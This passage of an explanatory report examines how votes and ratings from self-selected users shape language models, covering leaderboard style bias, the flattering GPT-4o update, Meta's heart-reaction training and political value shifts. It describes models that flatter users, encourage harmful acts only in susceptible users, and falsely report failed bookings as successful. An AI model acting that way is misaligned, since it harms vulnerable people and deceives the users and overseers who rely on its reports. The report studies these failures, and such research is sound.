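Style control adjusts the ranking but doesn't change the votes. A developer who trains a reward model on the original votes still teaches it to score longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning then exaggerates that preference. To prevent this, the developer would need to build a similar correction into training.

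Voters' taste for certain styles seems to last. LMArena found that the γ values stayed fairly stable over time, although Arena describes voters' preferences in general as "a moving target". A developer who tunes for length and formatting can therefore expect to keep benefiting for a while, even as the prompts change.

### Comparisons during ordinary chats

Showdown collects votes differently from Arena. People chat with a model of their choice in Scale's chat application, which occasionally offers a comparison. If they accept, they see one reply from their current model and one from another, with the models' names hidden. After they vote, the conversation continues from the winning reply, and the application suggests switching to the model that wrote it.

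On Showdown, people can skip a comparison before either reply appears, so their decision to take part can't depend on how good the replies are. On Arena, someone who finds two replies equally dull may leave without voting. Showdown's prompts also look more like everyday use than Arena's, with 12.4% about coding and 4% about reasoning tasks. Arena's coding share is about twice as high, although the two sites classify prompts differently.

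Versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but everyday prompts included too few difficult ones for this to affect the overall result. A developer who used the overall vote to choose between the two could release the version that is worse at hard problems.

Scale allows one account per person and verifies its users. About 60% of participants took part in three or fewer comparisons, and people with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of the total. Scale concludes that its users are mostly casual and that no small group dominates. This rules out dominance by a few frequent voters, but self-selection can still affect who joins.

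Showdown's users are far from representative of the public. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or over. This matters because HUMAINE found that preferences differ most by age. Scale reports that 88.6% have a college degree and that more than half have an advanced or professional one. It took this information from résumés, which suggests that many users had registered with Scale to find work.

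Both education figures are probably too high, because Scale defines the "college" group to include current students and the "professional" group to include people with a bachelor's degree and a job. Even so, Showdown's users are probably much better educated than the public.

In September 2025 Llama 4 Maverick tied for last among Showdown's 13 models, so Meta's investment doesn't seem to have helped the model. All its rivals were newer, and the result can't show how much of the experimental version's success on Arena came from tuning.

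Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, whereas Scale promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, or any similar data less than 60 days old. Scale's policy makes it harder to tune a model to Showdown's users, but developers could still learn lasting preferences, such as a liking for long replies, from older data. Scale acknowledges that its leaderboard, like Arena's, could be open to the coordinated voting that researchers have studied. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this on Showdown because they can't see the votes.

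## Ratings inside chat products, and flattery

People visit Arena to compare models, but someone who rates a reply inside ChatGPT or Meta AI was usually doing something else, such as fixing a spreadsheet or deciding whether to text an ex. They know what they wanted, so developers can learn things from their ratings that they can't learn from a voting site. But the conversation also contains a good deal of information about the person who will rate the reply, and people may reward a model for agreeing with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

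### What a rating records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether a user liked one reply, without comparing it to another. ChatGPT also occasionally shows two replies to the same message and asks which is better, which produces a comparison like an Arena vote. Developers can infer satisfaction from what the user does next. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used signals such as whether the user replied, how long their reply was and whether it sounded positive. None of these methods checks whether an answer was true or whether the advice worked.

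Users also seem to use thumbs ratings mainly for certain problems. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose them for unhelpful or irrelevant replies, but some looked for another way to report replies that seemed potentially harmful. A harmful reply could therefore get fewer thumbs-down ratings than an unhelpful one.

Inferred satisfaction covers far more conversations. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) had a language model judge the mood of developers' follow-up messages to a coding assistant inside Google. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, and the labels matched human judgments 75% of the time. They point out that people can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

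People often say what they think of a reply in their next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found such comments in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training a model on the content of these comments improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

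### How few replies get a rating

Measured rates vary by product, but most are below 5%:

- On BlenderBot 3x, a Meta research chatbot, 2.6% of messages got a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). About 31% of users rated something.
- On Google's coding assistant, Nam and colleagues found thumbs on 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations.
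- On Asta, a set of AI tools for scientists, *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports thumbs on fewer than 2% of reports.
- On a public tool that reviews research papers, users voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%, according to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026).
- On Meta AI, about 0.1% of replies get a heart, the "Love" reaction, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

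A few people can supply many of these ratings. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) studied students who received AI comments on their English essays. The students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed, and 92% of the ratings were likes. Of the 259 students who rated anything, ten heavy users gave a median of 18.5 ratings. If their mean was close to that median, these ten students, 4% of the raters, supplied nearly a third of the 588 ratings.

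People also rate mostly when they feel strongly. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), users' ratings of an assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs clustered at 1 and 5 out of 5. Outside annotators who scored transcripts from the user's point of view gave an average of only 2.7. The paper attributes this to the annotators' stricter standards, so it doesn't show what users who left no rating thought.

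As with votes, a low rate causes bias only if the people who rate, or the moments they choose, go with a particular preference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

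The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second and more detailed account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't say what that signal was.

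Developers combine several rewards into one score, so a reward can lose influence even if it doesn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the model is equally likely to give either reply before training and β is 0.1, it gives the candid reply 88% of the time after training on the primary signal alone. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total weight, the two signals cancel out and the share falls to 50%. At 40% of the weight, it falls to 23%.

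Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

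OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because, if thumbs ratings favour agreeable replies, a model trained partly on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

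OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain the known limitations of each update. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and explore "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. It proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give direct feedback. This could catch problems earlier, but people who volunteer to test unfinished models are self-selected too.

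OpenAI didn't establish how much user ratings contributed to the model's flattery, though commentators often cite the episode as proof that ratings make models flatter people. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It described user feedback as "likely amplifying the shift", so the shift may have had another cause, and said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. To measure each change's contribution, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the thumbs signal, then without each of the other changes, and compare the results. Neither account reports such a test, how many users gave ratings, or whether those users differed from the rest.

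### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta has published more direct evidence, from researchers who changed only the weight on user reactions in training. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities, so they trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI user would give a reply a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week, a link slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-up.

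They used a million examples, and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the reward model had enough to learn from. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
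|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The method increased hearts as intended, but the 28% gain was small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so the training mostly rewarded what pleased people in emotional conversations.

The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. The reward model also tended to penalise refusals, even appropriate ones, and was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

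This happens partly because the reward model counts a reply without a heart as a zero, whether the reader disliked it or never reacts to replies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a useful answer pleases 90% of readers, and one in 1,000 of those leaves a heart. A warm goodbye pleases only 60%, but three in 1,000 of those leave one. The goodbye then gets hearts from 0.18% of all readers and the answer from 0.09%, so the goodbye scores higher although fewer people like it.

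Han and colleagues also found that the reward model's scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. The reward model can therefore predict hearts very well, but this does not show that a chatbot that gets more hearts is more helpful.

A later Meta project used user reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, react with an emoji or write feedback, but found these unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

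Users often didn't rate an early clarifying question but gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, which taught the thumbs model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They also tended to click at the end of a chat, when polite flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the models could score a reply by its topic instead of its quality. A representative sample of users would not fix these problems if most people click in the same way. Asking for ratings at random moments might help with the first two.

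Nie and colleagues therefore used only two of these predictions, for continuing the chat and for a thumbs-up, and only to help choose replies as fine-tuning examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use of the characters, but with version 12, people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. A reward model trained on public chats scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while a second, trained on internal chats, did so only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

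These tests measured how much people used the characters, and a flattering character might well do better on that measure. The tests also show that ratings aren't the only source of an exaggerated style. When Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

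### Models that treat susceptible users differently

In a chat product, the person rating a response also wrote the prompt, so the conversation may reveal what that person would reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model could learn from this.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users. The conversations covered therapy-like chats, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations. In one version of the therapy chats, 98% of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, and 2% rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.

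The model learned to encourage the 2% of users who were susceptible while still giving the others appropriate advice. This earned more reward than treating everyone alike because it pleased both groups. Williams and colleagues had hinted in the susceptible users' backgrounds that they were gullible, but the effect remained when they left these hints out.

A model that behaved the same way with everyone would have had to disappoint one group, and the majority's ratings would probably have restrained it. Once the model could tell the groups apart, those ratings no longer protected the minority. A perfectly representative sample of users would still include the same 2%, and their ratings would reward the same behaviour.

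The harm was also hard to detect, because this model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but it could also lead to new harmful behaviour. With this filter, the booking assistant no longer learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking.

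The users in this study were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. They acknowledge that the scenario about risky behaviour is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how many real users would reward bad advice.

### Filtering out careless users

Some ratings are bad because the user clicked without reading. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find these users without checking their ratings. The product shows each user pairs of replies from two models, one known to be better. A user who reads carefully should choose the better model's reply more often than one who clicks at random.

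They give each user an attentiveness score η between 0 and 1. If careful users choose the better model with average probability μ, then

P(user chooses the better model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

A user with η = 0 chooses at random, and one with η = 1 chooses like a careful annotator. If a careful annotator picks the better model 74% of the time (μ = 0.74) and a user picks it 62% of the time, then η = (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.74 − 0.5) = 0.5.

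This estimate is noisy when each user makes few comparisons. Cai and Li therefore start with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users and combine it with each user's record to estimate that user's score. They use these scores to improve the guess and repeat both steps until the estimates stabilise, a standard method called expectation-maximisation. Developers can then discard comparisons from users with low scores.

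Cai and Li tested whether filtering out inattentive users improves training, using 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model simulated careful users' choices, and the other users chose at random some of the time. They trained a model with DPO on all the comparisons, and again on only those from the most attentive 80% of users. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points across four tests. It made no difference when both replies came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

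The method assumes that every careful user prefers the better model equally often. On a real product, the filter would treat someone who reads closely but prefers the weaker model's short answers as careless, and remove their choices. If the better model also flatters more, people who enjoy flattery would look especially attentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when tastes differ. Even so, the filter detects random clicking, and most people who reward flattery probably do it deliberately.

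### Unusual raters and shared tastes

A model may become flattering because the users who rate replies enjoy flattery more than other users do, or because most users enjoy it. These causes need different remedies, but they can look identical in a log of ratings.

The table shows two invented cases. In both, the starting model is equally likely to write a flattering or a candid reply, and training uses β = 0.1.

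| | Raters who prefer flattery | All users who prefer flattery | Flattering replies after training on raters | Flattering replies after training on a representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual raters | 60% | 40% | 98% | 2% |
| Shared taste | 75% | 60% | 99.998% | 98% |

A representative sample solves the problem when the raters' taste is unusual, but if most users share that taste, the sample corrects a 15-point error in the votes and barely changes what the model writes.

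Published evidence suggests that shared tastes matter, but doesn't show how much. Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies in which RLHF seemed to contribute to sycophancy. RLHF usually relied on paid annotators at the time, so people who choose to rate responses can't be the only source of sycophancy.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over a personal decision. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

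These ratings came only from people who chose to give them, so they can't show whether other users would have approved. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the kind of people who give feedback may have changed over that time. In a separate test with artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, which makes it less likely that unusual raters explain the whole pattern.

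A company could separate self-selection from a general taste for flattery by asking a random sample of users, including people who never rate anything, to choose between flattering and candid replies. If the sample chooses flattery less often than the usual raters do, the difference measures self-selection. If most of the sample still chooses flattery, the taste is widely shared, and recruiting more raters won't remove it.

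Developers then have to ask people a different question, perhaps at a later time, or give weight to a standard other than approval, such as accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, and some said "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have recorded that regret, whoever gave it.

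## Whether curated data narrows a model's values

Arena's voters like long replies, and a model trained on their votes will probably write them. The same votes wouldn't necessarily change what the model writes about abortion or immigration. There is much less evidence about effects on moral or political positions than about effects on style.

A model's positions can shift, so that its average answer moves closer to one group's. They can also narrow, so that it gives the same answer nearly every time to a question that divides people. Researchers need to measure both changes, because a model could become more uniform without favouring either side.

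### What a convincing test needs

To show that curators changed a model's values, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on feedback from different people and keep everything else the same, including the prompts, the replies on offer, the number of judgments and the training method. They would also have to ask the model the same moral and political questions before and after training. They would need the earlier answers to know which views the model already had, and a second group of curators to know whether anyone's feedback would have had the same effect.

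To isolate the effect of self-selection, one group would have to be people who chose to take part, and the other a representative sample of the people the model serves. Researchers would also need to repeat each training run, because two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

Kilcher and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on conversations from OpenAssistant's volunteers and gave it some of the political tests that other researchers had used on ChatGPT. They standardised the prompts, drew several answers to each question and kept the most common one. They found the model's political leanings "more balanced and varied" than ChatGPT's.

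This is weak evidence that the volunteers made the model balanced. The model was compared with ChatGPT, a different model with different training, rather than with itself before fine-tuning. Keeping only the most common answer also hides how often the model would have given another one. The project also had a rule about giving at least two viewpoints, and an instruction to tell users who insisted on an opinion that the assistant has none of its own. Either would make a model look balanced whatever the volunteers believed. Kilcher and colleagues call the results very preliminary.

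### Survey answers before and after human feedback

In an older study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models with and without human feedback. They recorded the probability that each of nine models gave to each answer on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

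Their score for each question is

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

The distance is the smallest total movement of probability that would turn one set of answers into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four answers, and a model always gives the second. Half the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

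The table shows average scores for two models trained only on text and for two later models, from the same companies, that were also trained with human feedback.

| Group | OpenAI, text only (davinci) | OpenAI, with feedback (text-davinci-003) | AI21, text only (j1-grande) | AI21, with feedback (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
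| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's earlier model was about equally close to both ends of the political scale, while the later one was 0.05 closer to very liberal people than to very conservative people. But the later model was further than the earlier one from all three groups, including very liberal people. Narrowing probably explains this, because a model that always gives one answer can't match a group whose members disagree. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 tended to express only a group's dominant view. For example, its answers showed over 99% approval of Joe Biden.

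The models trained with human feedback moved toward the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The lean wasn't uniform, since even text-davinci-003 expressed conservative views on religion. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (2024) also reports that GPT-3.5 was further from human groups in the emotions it expressed than models without feedback were. It found no clear political lean in the models on tweets about *Roe v. Wade*.

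These before-and-after comparisons can't show that the people giving feedback caused the change. The companies didn't fully describe their models, so the models in each pair may differ in other ways. The feedback also came from paid workers, so volunteers can't have caused the shift.

### Changing the mix of opinions

Researchers have more control when they write the training data themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used the same Pew questions to create training sets with known mixtures of opinion. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the two majorities fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200, 156 and 104 questions respectively.

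The researchers set aside half of the questions and wrote 25 rewordings of each remaining question for training. They then made 11 versions of each training set, raising the share of answers from one group's majority from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In the 60% Democratic version, for example, 60% of the answers came from the Democratic majority and the rest from the Republican majority.

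Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B went through this training. Each began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers. Some then went through DPO, which trained them to prefer one majority's answer to the other's, or GRPO, which rewarded them for choosing the target answer, or both. When there were several stages, the earlier ones used an even mixture, so that any imbalance came from the last stage.

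Liu and colleagues then counted how often each model's answer matched either majority, and what share of those matches were with the first group. After SFT alone on training answers that were 60% Democratic, 72% of Llama's matches were Democratic, so the model had amplified the imbalance by 12 percentage points. When DPO on the 60% mixture followed balanced SFT, 75% of the matches were Democratic.

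The table averages the results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that were uneven but not one-sided. The largest possible average is 25 points. A negative number means the model leaned less than its training data.

| Training | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 points | −5.0 points |
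| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 points | −6.6 points |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 points | −7.7 points |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 points | −10.3 points |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 points | −8.8 points |

SFT alone therefore exaggerated the majority's opinions about as much as SFT followed by DPO. On questions outside the training data, the models moved only part of the way toward the opinions of the group that supplied more answers. For example, curators' answers about gun laws may influence a model's answers about taxes, but less than its answers about gun laws.

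Part of the amplification comes from how Liu and colleagues measured it. They recorded only each model's most likely answer, so a model that gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would score 100% Democratic. When they repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, amplification remained but was smaller on all five training paths, with the largest drop for SFT. It largely disappeared when they trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering, and the models' answers then roughly matched the training mixture.

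Reversing the order of the options revealed a more serious problem. In most cases, the effect reversed too, so a model trained mainly on Democratic answers now looked more Republican. The model had apparently learned to favour certain option numbers, which on these scales often go with one side's views. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect, especially after DPO or GRPO. The experiment is good evidence that training can exaggerate an imbalance in its data, but much weaker evidence that the models acquired a political outlook they would express in conversation.

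Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could undo a political lean. They started with 11 versions of Llama whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought all of them back to the middle. After DPO on an even mixture, the models stayed close to where they had started, and correcting the strongest leans took a clear majority of opposing answers. When DPO and then GRPO followed SFT, no mixture in the last stage could rebalance four of the 11. If a company fine-tunes on one group's replies, balanced votes collected later may therefore do little to correct the result.

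No curators took part in this experiment. Every "Democratic" answer was the most common answer among Democrats, even on the many questions where Democrats and Republicans differed only slightly. Real curators also contribute far fewer opinions. Adding five academic test questions for every opinion question left most of the amplification in place, but political opinions probably make up much less than a sixth of ordinary chat data.

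### Why ordinary votes may change positions less

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on datasets that developers use in practice. At regular points during training, they asked the models 550 questions from PRISM on topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each free-form answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and it agreed with the researchers in 92 of the 100 cases they checked.

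Fine-tuning the same small Llama model on two datasets shifted its answers about immigration in different directions. WildChat conversations raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by an OpenAI model, raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts were similar to the leanings of the data, where 72% of the sampled WildChat replies were neutral and 67% of the sampled Alpaca replies were supportive.

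Real users wrote the questions in WildChat, but ChatGPT wrote the replies that the model learned to imitate, so the model's neutrality isn't good evidence that users shaped its values. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. The same problem affects ShareGPT and other collections of shared chats, because people who share conversations choose which topics appear, but most of the opinions in the replies are the chatbot's.

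After SFT, the researchers trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback, in which an AI model rated the replies, and HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from people. They conclude that this training changed the models' values little or not at all, but some of their results don't fit that conclusion well. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised support by 0.01 with DPO, but by 0.20 with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. The changes with PPO and SimPO are larger than the 0.15 change that Alpaca produced on immigration.

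Bhatia and colleagues' explanation for the small changes is still persuasive. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected replies usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style. To test this explanation, they generated pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they always marked the supporting reply as better, DPO increased support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO had no effect, which they attribute to its KL penalty. Preference training can therefore change a model's positions when the preferred and rejected replies take different positions.

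This also explains why DPO had such a large effect in the Pew experiment, where every pair contrasted one group's opinion with another's. Voters on Arena and compar:IA rarely get such a choice, if the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues surveyed are representative. Volunteers who write replies, as OpenAssistant's did, have more chance to pass on their opinions, because they aren't limited to choosing among models' replies and because developers can use their text for SFT.

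### Training on different groups' feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published experiment to the ideal test, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The replies came from a model without safety filters, so that some would be offensive.

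Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate copies of the same model on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven models and had GPT-4o-mini score the new replies.

| Feedback compared | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberal feedback |
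| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White participants' feedback |
| Female and male | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with female feedback |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the researchers describe them as about three to five percentage points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the difference between women's and men's feedback was about a seventh of that. The difference between liberal and conservative feedback was proportionally larger, because training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083.

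Conservative and Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, respectively. People who give most replies a high rating provide fewer contrasts for DPO to learn from. That might be enough to explain the weaker effect, so these results don't mean that conservative or Black participants wanted colder replies.

How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than the raters' gender. Training lowered toxicity by 0.242 when they kept every toxicity rating, but by only 0.158 when they kept just the majority's rating for each reply. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between using women's and men's feedback.

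The experiment shows that changing who gives feedback can change a model even when the starting model and training method stay the same. But it measured how the replies came across, not which positions they took. The participants were paid recruits, so the experiment compared demographic groups rather than volunteers with everyone else. Each person rated only five of the 1,761 prompts and replies, so the groups' training sets may have differed in which ones they covered.

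### Other reasons for models to share values

Models from different companies often lean the same way on surveys of values. Self-selected curators could be one cause, but at least four others could produce the same pattern.

The text that models learn from before anyone rates a reply can affect their values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

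The same contrast was already present in Llama and Gemma before post-training, and it persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical preference data. So two developers could collect the same votes and still end up with reward models that have different values. The experiment explains a difference between models rather than a similarity, but it shows that values from pretraining can survive training on people's preferences. Models pretrained on much the same web pages could therefore share values.

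Developers' written rules are another possible cause. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators apply the labels, but a project manager or client often decides which values to prioritise. If several companies tell annotators to prefer polite, neutral replies, their models will become more alike even if the annotators have little in common.

Developers also train models on other models' output. Liu and colleagues had versions of Llama with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions about mathematics, common sense or academic subjects, and trained smaller models on those answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion, but the smaller models still leaned slightly toward the views of the version whose answers they were trained on. Agreement scores differed by about 63 percentage points on average between the opposing Llama versions, and by between 1.5 and 5.6 points between the smaller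 models. The effect is small, but a widely used model could spread its leanings to many others without any curator expressing a view.

Finally, paid annotators supplied much of the early human feedback, including for the OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues studied. The annotators' own politics may not explain why those models resembled liberal, educated Americans, since only 17% of the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT gave their nationality as American. OpenAI's instructions, or its choice of contractors who agreed with its researchers, could have mattered more.

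### How much comes from volunteers and users

There is currently no basis for saying how much of a model's moral or political positions comes from volunteers or users. Training on one-sided opinions can shift a model, and changing who rates replies can alter its tone. But nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same model on feedback from self-selected curators and from a representative sample, then compares its positions before and after.

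The same evidence is missing for every kind of curation. OpenAssistant's political tests had no baseline. A model trained on Arena conversations was tested for win rate and academic knowledge, but not for its opinions. Meta varied the weight given to users' heart reactions and reported changes in helpfulness, tone and safety. OpenAI's accounts of the flattering GPT-4o update don't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on political answers. Companies could run the test on their own users' ratings, but outsiders don't have the data.

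Outsiders could run this comparison on compar:IA. They could take pairs of replies whose licences allow training, show them to a representative panel of French speakers, and train two copies of a model, one on the site's votes and one on the panel's. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes a useful way to keep such a comparison fair. It uses 30 preference pairs per question for each demographic group and separate questions for testing, although its pairs come from survey answers rather than chat ratings. The researchers would also need to shuffle the answer options and ask for free-form replies, in case the models had only learned to pick certain numbers.

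Even if the two copies ended up with the same positions, the site's voters and the panel could still hold different views, because the pairs might contain too few political disagreements to reveal the difference. The researchers would have to repeat the test with replies that take opposing positions, and then check how often real users see such a choice.

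## Repeated retraining on curated outputs

The experiments described so far mostly cover one course of training. Once a company releases a model, people share and rate its replies, which gives developers data for the next version. Researchers call it a "self-consuming loop" when a model is repeatedly trained on the outputs of its earlier versions. Small preferences can add up over many rounds, so a bias that looks harmless in one version might become harmful in a later one.

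Much of the research on such loops concerns indiscriminate retraining, in which each model learns from a random sample of the previous model's outputs. Errors accumulate and rare kinds of output disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Curation also narrows the outputs, because curators select the ones they prefer, and would do so even if every model copied its training data perfectly.

### Picking one output and training on it

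Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed the simplest loop of this kind. One of their examples is the image generator Midjourney. It makes four images for each prompt, the user asks for a larger version of one, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. In general, the loop works as follows:

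1. The current model produces K outputs.
2. A curator picks one of them. The chance of picking output x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its score.
3. Developers train the next model to imitate the picks.
4. The next model produces new outputs, and the process repeats.

With two candidates, step 2 is the Bradley-Terry model. If p_t(x) is the probability that the model in round t produces x, then

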